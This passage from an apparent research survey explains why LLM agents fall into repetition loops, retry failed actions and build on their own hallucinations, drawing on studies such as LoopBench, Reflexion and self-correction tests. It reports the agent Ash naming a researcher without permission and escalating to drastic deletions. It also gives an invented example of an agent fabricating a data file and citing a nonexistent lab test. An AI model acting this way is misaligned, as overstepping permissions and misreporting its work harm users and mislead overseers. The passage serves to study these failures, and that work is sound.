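A model can also loop when no step is hard. In a second version of the graph task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after a wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were off by a few points, and the path it ranked first at one visit to the junction ranked first again at the next 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable path, even if the margin is only 21% to 20%, so a tiny error is enough to send the model down the same dead end repeatedly.

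Pipis and colleagues conclude that the model's errors persist over time. The model can't be repeating text only because it copies its own earlier choices, since the second-ranked path also stayed the same 60% of the time, although greedy decoding never takes it.

The researchers saw something similar in a real response from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made the same error several times, each time running into a contradiction and restarting.

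Raising the temperature works much better here. Greedy decoding solved 44% of these graph tasks, while every tested temperature above 0 solved about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as in the training data. Temperature can make up for small errors because a little randomness is enough to reach the other options, but it can't make up for a step the model never learned to recognise. Changing the training data can also help with small errors. When the training walks slightly avoided paths they had already tried, greedy decoding no longer looped at all.

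The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues found makes both mechanisms worse, though neither depends on it. Pipis and colleagues added looping examples to the training data for the first graph task, at a rate of one in a thousand. The model started its walks much as before, but once it had returned to the start a few times, its probability of returning again climbed toward 1. A few repetitive pages in a language model's training text might have the same effect.

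### LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, with 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations, such as square roots and long division to hundreds of digits. The other four are puzzles that require careful record-keeping, such as the Tower of Hanoi. A numerical loop is a repeated block of digits with a total length above 500, and a statement loop is a repeated sentence or group of sentences. The table shows some of the loop rates. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the last two models at their providers' default settings.

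| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it, not a reasoning model | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

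The rates for numerical loops probably count some correct answers as loops. One of the examples published by Duan and colleagues asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would exceed their limit of 500 digits, which they chose because, they write, no problem needs more. The rates for statement loops are more informative and differ more clearly between models. Models without reasoning training had statement loops in less than 3% of their answers.

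Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Much of the conflict disappears when statement loops and numerical loops are counted separately. Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both the DeepSeek-Qwen and Qwen3 families, but in Qwen3 numerical loops become more common, which cancels this out in the total. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen3-8B had far fewer statement loops than a DeepSeek model four times as large.

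Closed models did better but still looped. Most of them didn't loop at all on AIME 2025, so the LoopBench rates don't show how often they loop in ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 also date from 2025. The evidence on newer models comes mostly from small and medium-sized open ones. Chen and Wang included Qwen3.6-35B in their tests and still found loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes models with 26 and 31 billion parameters that repeated a short phrase until they reached the length limit. It distinguishes this from "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing the same uncertain fact. A test for exact repetition would miss doom looping. None of these experiments covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

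### What randomness and penalties can do

On LoopBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of the problems at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. Most other models also looped less as the temperature rose, but Phi-4-reasoning's numerical loops rose from 20% to 39% over this range, while its statement loops fell from 33% to 9%. Duan and colleagues changed the rules for discarding improbable tokens along with the temperature, so these figures don't isolate the effect of temperature. A high temperature can also make reasoning less accurate, so a program could raise it only once an agent appears to be stuck.

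Discarding improbable tokens can itself prevent a model from leaving a loop. If the top-p threshold is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of 0.92, that token alone reaches the threshold. The software then discards all other tokens, and the model has to continue the loop. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages they tested, depending on the model, were fully locked by the end of the measurement. A low temperature makes locking more likely if the software applies it before top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of only about 0.82 is enough to lock a position.

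Removing top-p doesn't solve the problem, however. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and records 360 times at a temperature of 0.6. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 of the replies looped until they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens. When no tokens were discarded, 53 still did. If the tokens that would end a loop have a very small probability, the model is unlikely to pick one before the reply reaches its limit.

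Repetition penalties lower the score of tokens that have already appeared. Duan and colleagues applied a mild one to all their open models, so the high rates on LoopBench occurred despite it. Strong penalties damage other text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a more selective method, DRY, which penalises a token only if it would extend a copied passage. Chen and Wang found that DRY reduced loops but lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. When a user asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. That would be a serious drawback for a coding agent, which has to issue the same test command after every edit.

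### Before and during a loop

Duan and colleagues examined the internal workings of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, to see how loops begin. Statement loops usually started when a model was stuck. The model repeatedly proposed a new approach and failed, returning to the same few ideas. Just before the exact repetition started, words such as "Wait" and "But" became unusually frequent. The model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, also gave more weight to earlier instances of these words.

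Duan and colleagues conclude that this surge of attention triggers the loop. Their comparison of 50 looping responses with 50 others shows that the two occur together. But a stuck model will write "Wait" more often whether or not the word contributes to the loop, and they didn't test what happens when the word is removed.

Words like "Wait" occur where many continuations are possible, so entropy is still high just before the loop. An alarm triggered by the sudden fall in entropy to nearly zero would therefore go off only after exact repetition had begun. Over several cycles, the model's internal activity also becomes almost identical from one cycle to the next.

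The loop may then continue because of how the models distribute attention. Both models attended mostly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, with little in between, which gives a V shape when plotted. This works well in normal writing, but in a loop the recent tokens are all copies. The model therefore bases its next token mainly on repeated text and very little on the earlier part, where it was still making progress. This explanation fits the rising probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured, but the attention pattern was observed in only two models. *LoopGuard* (2026) reports that researchers have also designed prompts that deliberately drive models into sustained repetition.

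### Predicting a statement loop

Because the ideas start to circle before the words do, Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops in advance. They trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal activity and give each sentence a score $x_i$, which is higher when the activity resembles a loop. They then added up the scores by a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - k)$$

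Here $k$ is the average score in responses without loops. Ordinary sentences keep the sum near zero, and a series of high scores makes it grow. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model. For example, suppose $k$ is 0.2, the threshold is 1 and the sum has to stay above it for three sentences. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 produce sums of 0, 0.7, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6. The single high score in second place doesn't push the sum above the threshold, and the alarm goes off at the sixth sentence.

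Across eight open models, the method predicted 64% to 76% of loops before they started. Its warnings came an average of 37 to 51 sentences before the loop, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of the responses that never looped.

Half of the test responses contained loops, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where loops are rarer. If 50 out of 1,000 responses looped, the method would catch 37 of them and raise 228 false alarms at the rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. This might be acceptable if an alarm led to something harmless, such as a second check, but Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and answer. For the same model, inserting it early raised the share of responses that finished their reasoning from 80% to 88%, but a finished response can still be wrong. The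 method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have.

### From repeated text to repeated actions

An agent's recent commands stay in its context as text, so a repeated command appears there just as a repeated sentence would. Commands are also structured text, which seems to be especially prone to loops. With the recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's replies to requests for structured output and in none of its replies to requests for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16% and 7%. They mention that loops also occur inside tool calls but didn't measure how often.

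The main difference is that an agent receives an observation between commands, which none of these experiments included. A new search result breaks the exact repetition and may lead the model to do something else. If the observation is the same error message each time, the command and the error together form a repeating unit, and self-reinforcement could plausibly begin. The laptop agent that keeps requesting user_preferences.txt would fit this description. It would also fit Proposition 3.1, since repeating the request is easier than working out that the file never existed. But the proposition depends on how often the easy step appears in the training text, and nobody has measured that for an agent's retries.

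A loop within a single reply also differs from a loop across steps. If the model repeats a sentence until it reaches the length limit, it may never write a command. In the early copy of AutoGPT's code that kept the previous command when it couldn't parse a reply, this could have directly caused a repeated action. In other agents it would more likely cause an error. Stagnant thoughts and repeated actions often occurred separately in the joint testing exercise, so how often a model repeats text is a poor guide to how often an agent built on it will repeat an action.

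## Why does an agent retry an action that has already failed?

When a command fails, the error message enters the agent's context, so the agent can correct itself and its next command should be different. Retrying the same command can still be right, for example when a server was briefly busy, but agents also retry when nothing in the environment has changed.

### The step as a function of context

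Let $C_t$ be the context at step $t$. At a temperature of 0, the model's action depends only on this text, so it is a function of the context, $a_t = f(C_t)$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the program builds the next context from all three:

$$C_{t+1} = U(C_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Suppose a failed action leaves the environment unchanged, so that repeating it would produce the same observation. The next context then depends only on the current one, so $C_{t+1} = F(C_t)$ for some function $F$. If the agent reaches a fixed point, a context $C^*$ for which $F(C^*) = C^*$, it repeats the same action until something outside the cycle stops it. If $F(F(C)) = C$ instead, the agent alternates between two actions.

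If the program deletes the failed step, the next context is identical to the last, so the first failure is already a fixed point. If the program keeps every step, the context grows each time and there is no fixed point. The agent may still repeat an action, but only if the model produces the same action for each longer context.

Once the context window is full, repeated failures can return the agent to an exact fixed point, where each new step leaves the context unchanged. Suppose the window holds five steps, and all five contain the same request and the same error. When the program drops the oldest copy and adds a new one, the text stays the same. AutoGPT's prompt included the date and time, so its contexts always differed slightly, but a new timestamp is unlikely to change the model's next action.

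At higher temperatures, the agent can leave a fixed point by chance. But if the context stays the same, so do the odds.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested what happens when the program deletes failed steps from the context. The agent used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, at temperature 0 for 24 simulated office tasks, with a limit of six steps. When failed calls and their error messages stayed in the context, 31% of the agent's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action, and 29% of runs ended in a loop. When the program deleted them, those figures rose to 80% and 67%. The 80% is close to the maximum, since a run with one successful step and then five identical failures has four repeats among five failed actions.

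### What the error message contributes

In one of these runs, with the failures left in the context, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It did the conversion at the first step. At the second step, it tried to write the file but gave the content as "str(54.6806)", a piece of Python code, when the tool probably required a plain value. It got an error and then made exactly the same call at each of the four remaining steps.

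Unclear error messages may not explain why an agent repeats a failed call. Gumaan rewrote the error messages for two very small models. One version gave only the type of error, while the other named the correct arguments and included a hint. Neither measurably changed the probability that the model would repeat the call. A clearer message might still help a model find the right call, even if it doesn't make repeats less likely. For example, "No such file" doesn't tell the laptop agent whether the filename is wrong, whether it should create the file or whether it can do without one.

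In the main experiment, Gumaan put a failed call into the history of six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% before the failure was in the history to 54% afterwards. With greedy decoding, the share of cases in which the models would have written exactly this call rose from 0% to 19%.

Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", and 83% of the increase remained. Most of the increase therefore came from having the call in the context, much as a repeated sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it. On a second set of tasks, which involved repairing short programs, Python's error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but far too weakly to cancel the effect of having that code in the context.

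Agents may still do better with a record of their failures. Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones. The models would not have written these calls unprompted, so seeing them in the record could make them more likely. But a call that an agent has just chosen was already the most probable one in that context, and seeing it fail can make it less likely. This fits the results from the office tasks, where keeping the record reduced exact repeats from 80% to 31%.

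Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never reproduced the failed call exactly, even after seeing it, and within each model family the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to all six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against using it as a forecast. The experiments ran on a single laptop, and none of the models comes close to those behind the leading agents of 2026.

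### An observation identical to the last

Sometimes an action fails without an error message, and the environment looks the same as before. *Probing an Embodied LLM* studied this with the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. A mechanism that the model isn't told about determines which parts can move at any moment, and the model has 20 actions to move the part that unlocks the box. If it chooses a blocked part, the next observation shows the box unchanged. The model may try parts A, B and C in turn, learn little from any of them and later try all three again.

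In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 chose the actions and a robot arm carried them out. The model received colour images of the box, images with added depth information or an exact written description, with ten trials for each format. It solved eight of the ten trials in every format. It reached this success rate after 11 actions with colour images alone, but needed 15 with the exact description.

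The researchers suspected that mistakes in reading the images were helping. o1 misjudged the result of an action about 22% of the time with plain images and 5% with the description. But it made the most mistakes with the depth images, about 27%, and did worse with them than with plain images. The number of mistakes alone therefore can't explain the results, and ten trials per format are too few to draw strong conclusions about differences in speed.

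The second experiment tested the idea directly in a text-only simulation with GPT-4o. The program had a fixed probability of reporting the opposite of what an action had done. The researchers tried seven probabilities from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials each. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that level, or roughly two thirds of trials, when 40% of the reports were false, and then fell again. About 80% of trials contained loops when the reports were accurate. This share was about 26% lower at 40% false reports, its lowest point.

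These results fit the account of fixed points. When an action changes nothing else, a false report still changes the context, which may lead the model to choose a different action. But when 40% of reports are false, a report is wrong nearly as often as it is right, so it gives the model almost no information. GPT-4o still did better under these conditions, which suggests that it made very poor use of accurate reports.

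The researchers set the noise themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that noise improved success in this simulation, but weaker evidence that it did so by preventing loops. Some of the −0.69 correlation between loops and success would arise even if loops did no harm, because a trial ends as soon as the model succeeds, while a failed trial always runs for 20 actions and so has more chances to loop. The false reports may also have helped in other ways, such as by leading GPT-4o to try parts it would otherwise have ruled out.

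A better test would reduce loops without changing the observations. Chen and colleagues came close by training models to avoid repeated calls. In Qwen3-8B, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B also looped less after training, and their success rates rose by about 7 percentage points. Loops may therefore have caused some of the larger models' failures, while most of the smaller model's failures had other causes. This test doesn't fully isolate the effect of loops, because the training changed more than repetition. At points where Qwen3-8B had previously looped, the trained version ended the task 24% of the time, compared with 3.6% before.

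### A lost record, and a record the agent ignores

The laptop agent might read a review at its second step and note the prices. Ten steps later, the program replaces the older history with a summary that includes "researched several laptops" but not which pages the agent read. The agent searches again, finds the same review and opens it, because nothing in its context shows that it has already read that page.

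In 2023, many developers favoured the explanation that an agent retries a failed action because the earlier attempt is no longer in its memory. Chen and colleagues tested this on CodeGym, a collection of programming problems turned into tasks for agents with tools. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. It looped in 57.3% when the program shortened any history over 4,096 tokens, keeping the task and the six most recent messages and replacing the rest with a summary written by the model. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it looped in 64.7%.

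A second experiment shows more directly that the missing record causes repeats. Chen and colleagues took 300 points at which the agent was about to act and removed the most recent completed call and its result from the context. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in. The record's wording made little difference. At 150 other points, where the agent had previously looped, a one-line statement of the call and its result prevented repeats almost as well as the original text.

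Lost memory does cause repeated actions, as developers thought in 2023, but it isn't the only cause. The agent looped in 57.3% of runs with ordinary summaries and still looped in 29.0% of runs in which nothing was lost. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, it repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Summaries designed to preserve past actions didn't solve the problem. The agent looped in 52.0% of runs when the summary kept a trace of every executed call. When the summary kept a ledger of actions the agent had tried, the rate was 62.7%, worse than with an ordinary summary.

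Some of the repeats in the full-history runs may have been harmless, since the rule counts any call that returns the same result twice, but most were avoidable. After a version of the training that also used examples from other kinds of tasks, Qwen3-8B still had access to its full history but looped in only 10.1% of runs, and its success rate rose from 31.7% to 36.2%.

A more capable model seems to make better use of the record of its past actions. Chen and colleagues ran three Gemini models with and without summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history, but its looping also increased the most in relative terms, by a factor of 2.9, when the program summarised that history. For such a model, lost memory may be the main cause of the remaining loops.

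Repeated calls also occur outside programming puzzles. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, the agent looped on 22.4% of 830 questions before training. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, it made an average of 16.6 unproductive duplicate calls per task. These figures don't measure how often the earlier call had dropped out of the context.

More history can even make an agent perform worse. *TIDE* compared agents that could see their earlier steps with agents that saw only the task and the current observation. On FrozenLake, a grid puzzle that a model can in principle solve without feedback from earlier moves, several models did worse with the history. *TIDE* suggests that irrelevant details interfere with reasoning. Where history helped, the benefit levelled off as the agents saw more of it.

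### Past errors make new errors more likely

The agent's own mistakes are another risk in a long history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how these affect later steps. Models were given a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. Yet even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

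To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically count as a new one. For example, if the previous answer was 31 instead of 30 and the next word was worth 7, then 38 was correct.

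Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the context caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model is trained to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation after many wrong sums.

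Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the history filled with mistakes. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results more than plausible continuations. The program also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work out each sum from scratch. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

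Still, reasoning models can also get stuck in action loops. In *TIDE*, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B spent 34.3% of its actions in loops on Sudoku, compared with 22.5% for the ordinary version. But on the shopping site WebShop, the thinking version spent 4.5% of its actions in loops, compared with 36.7% for the ordinary one.

Self-conditioning suggests why an agent that has failed several times may be more likely to fail again. It can't by itself explain why an agent repeats one particular action, because the running-sum task has no error messages and a second mistake doesn't have to resemble the first. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including WebShop.

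How much history a model needs depends on the task. It can continue a running sum from the latest total, but an agent that has tried three filenames needs to know all three, or it may try one of them again. This difference would explain why removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason first, despite the finding that lost records cause repeats.

### Goals that don't tell the agent what to do next

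An agent can also loop when every command works. If a user asks for "a good comparison" of laptops, the agent can keep searching and adding laptops, because nothing it observes can show that the comparison is good enough. If the user asked for the price, weight and battery life of three laptops, the agent could at least check whether it had found them all.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a real case of an agent pursuing a goal it could not reach. The agent, called Ash, had named a researcher in a public post without permission, and the researcher, who was deliberately testing it, complained. Ash offered to remove the name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and eventually agreed to leave the server. The researcher rejected each step as insufficient, so nothing Ash did could count as success. Because Ash's actions became more drastic instead of repeating, a check for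 identical calls would have missed the problem.

Two requirements can also undo each other. Suppose the laptop comparison must include the battery life of every model and be no longer than 40 words, and the agent can't find a wording that does both:

| Step | Result of the check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 words, too long | Delete the battery life |
| 2 | Battery life missing | Add the battery life |
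| 3 | 48 words, too long | Delete the battery life |
| 4 | Battery life missing | Add the battery life |

The file alternates between two states. If the agent sees only the latest check, its context alternates too, so it repeats the same two actions. Clearer error messages wouldn't help, because each message already describes the problem correctly and each action fixes it. If the agent could also see its history, it could notice that it is undoing its own work, but it would still have to consider both requirements at once.

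Ash got into a similar cycle during the same dispute. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to ignore incoming messages and replied whenever someone else wrote to it. None of the experiments on Qwen3, GPT-4o or the smaller models deliberately set conflicting requirements, so how often they cause loops is unknown. An agent in this position needs to be able to tell the user that it can't meet both requirements, but AutoGPT's instructions ruled out asking the user for help.

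## How does an agent's own false statement become a premise it cannot drop?

In a hallucination loop, an agent gets stuck on a false statement that it wrote itself. An agent with conflicting requirements, by contrast, can get stuck even when everything in its context is true. The program usually labels which text came from the model and which came from a tool, but if the agent saves a guess to a file and then reads the file, the guess can come back labeled as tool output.

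### An invented file in five steps

Suppose the laptop agent has the price and weight of three laptops but can't find their battery life. This invented run shows how it could end up citing a test that never took place:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save a note that a lab measured the battery life and that the results are in battery_tests.csv | Note saved |
| 2 | Open battery_tests.csv | Error: no such file |
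| 3 | "Repair" the missing file by writing plausible figures under the same name | File saved |
| 4 | Open battery_tests.csv | Battery life of three laptops |
| 5 | Add the figures to the comparison and cite the lab test | Comparison saved |

The agent could have dropped the false statement after the error at the second step. The error alone suggests that the file never existed, but together with the agent's note about the file in the context, it suggests that a real file has gone missing. At the fourth step, the invented figures come back as an observation, in the same format as figures from a real review. The record of the third step still shows where they came from, but a summary may leave this out.

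If the program then asks a critic to review the comparison, the critic can check the figures against the file and find that they match. A critic that uses the same model and context also starts from the false note. To find the mistake, the critic would have to look for the lab test outside the agent's own files.

A filter for repeated calls would probably miss this loop, because the agent opens the file only twice and gets a different result each time.

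### Snowballing within one reply

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, described an earlier form of this problem, in which one false statement leads to others within a single reply. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and no such senators or routes existed, so a model that answered wrongly would have to invent a factor, a senator or a flight to justify its answer.

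ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, committing to an answer before doing any of the calculation it required. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731. In a new session, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3.

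ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often made these claims to stay consistent with their first word rather than from ignorance. But the correct reply was "no" in all their published examples of these checks, so a general tendency to answer "no" could explain part of the result.

Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced the errors, and both answered all the senator questions correctly. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a false claim that it rejected about 95% of the time when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Randomness can change the first word, but a wrong word stays in the context once the model has written it.

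*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text, which a false premise in the context can strengthen. Today's reasoning models usually work through a problem before answering, so they are less likely to commit to a bare "yes" or "no". An agent can still commit early by naming a file or writing a plan, and the program may include that text in every later step.

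### How a guess becomes a memory

AutoGPT labelled retrieved memories as events from the agent's past. A false statement in an old reply, such as a claim that the agent had collected user feedback, could therefore be retrieved and presented as something that had happened.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) calls the build-up of hallucinated facts in an agent's memory "memory contamination". It describes agents that save every fact they extract, including false ones, and use these facts in later answers.

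Summaries can make the problem worse by leaving out doubt. For example, "the third laptop may last ten hours, but I haven't checked" could become "battery life: ten hours". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that systems that extract facts from conversations turned casual, hedged remarks into confident statements with dates. In its tests of agents that pass conclusions from step to step, one wrong memory persisted through every later step in all five models. The agent could not work out the conclusion again because the original source was no longer in the context. These tests show how an error spreads once it is in memory, but not how often agents store one.

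Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a case from an agent that played Pokémon Blue. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the agent kept a list of goals, and the program replaced its history of actions with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations.

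False information about the game sometimes got into both the goals and the summaries, a problem the Google report calls "context poisoning". This could take a very long time to undo, perhaps because correcting one copy of the false information left the others in place. Meanwhile, the agent could become fixated on impossible goals and sometimes resorted to strategies such as making all its own Pokémon faint. According to the report, the critic did not reliably prevent these fixations and was one of their causes. The evidence comes from watching the agent play, so it can't show how often the critic helped.

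A false statement doesn't always trap an agent. *SWE-Bench Failures*, Ritchie's case study for Surge AI, compares three models on the same software problem. When information was missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucinations compounded and it failed. Claude Sonnet 4 made early mistakes but recovered, and GPT-5 solved the problem without hallucinating. The case shows that an agent can recover without starting over, though one task can't establish which model is most reliable.

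### Reflexion

An agent that can store its mistakes might also store lessons from them. Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023) built such an agent in *Reflexion*. A language model, called the actor, chooses actions and receives the observations, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. After a failure, another model call uses the record of the attempt to write a short reflection on what went wrong. The program saves the reflection in a memory that holds one to three entries, resets the environment and runs the actor again with the saved reflections in its context, without changing the model itself.

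In one test, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated house described in text. It saw both objects on desk 1, took the mug and went to desk 2. There was no lamp on desk 2, but the agent wrote that it had found one there. It tried to use the lamp twice, and both times the reply was "Nothing happens."

In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. It did not mention the invented lamp. It succeeded on the next attempt. The reflection seems to have helped, because an agent that retried without reflections needed six attempts at the same task. Resetting the environment probably helped too, because it removed the false sentence from the context.

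The agent solved 63% of 134 tasks of this kind on its first attempt. With reflections, it solved 130 of them, or 97%, within 12 attempts. Without reflections, retrying raised the share solved to only 75%. On 100 questions that required searching Wikipedia, reflections raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51%. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 91% with Reflexion and 80% without it. Reflexion didn't help on the shopping site WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped the test after four attempts without improvement.

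The household agent also reflected if it took more than 30 actions, or if it repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles. Shinn and colleagues treated this repetition as a sign of hallucination, and their failure analysis counted even two identical actions in a row with the same observation as a hallucination.

This rule works for the desk lamp, because the agent repeated its action after falsely writing that it had found a lamp. In general, though, the rule detects action loops, so it would flag an agent that correctly polls a server and miss the invented battery test. In the joint testing exercise, Model F hallucinated in most of its runs but seldom repeated an action. Shinn and colleagues report that hallucination was the most common reason for failure in the household tasks, but their result shows only that failing agents often repeated their actions.

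### Correction with and without an answer key

Reflexion's evaluator often had information that an agent wouldn't have in ordinary use. In the household tasks, the simulation signaled to the program whether the agent had succeeded. For the Wikipedia questions, the program compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent reflected only when its answer was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens without this help. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the program checked the answer against an answer key and requested a review only if the answer was wrong. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

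| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the program has the answer key, it requests reviews only of wrong answers, so a review can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without the key, the model has to judge its own answers, and GPT-3.5 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions per set, so its loss on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% after one review that asked it to report serious problems, but only to 58% when it was asked simply to verify the answer.

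Some of the improvement with an answer key may not come from reflection. If a question has four options and the model learns that its first choice was wrong, a random guess among the other three is right a third of the time. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) found that reflection improved the answers of nine models, but the same caveat applies because the models reflected only on multiple-choice questions they had answered incorrectly.

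Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with Reflexion's. A model can often use reliable feedback that it has failed, but it may not be able to detect the failure itself. Reflexion also reports some evidence of this. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, plain GPT-4 solved 30. It solved 34 when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the failures, but only 26 when it reflected without tests. With so few problems, these differences could be due to chance, but they agree with Huang and colleagues' much larger test of GPT-3.5.

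Tests that the model writes are only a partly external check. The computer runs them, but they can contain the same misunderstanding as the program. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, about 16% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues think this is why Reflexion did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 on MBPP.

Adding more copies of the same model as critics may not solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses per problem, they were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the most common of nine independent answers.

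### Self-correction in newer models

The results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared the first answers of 29 open models with the answers they gave after revising without outside information. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages. It lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

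The effect depends partly on how accurate the model is to begin with. If a model's first answers have accuracy $A$, and revision corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, then its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A\,h$$

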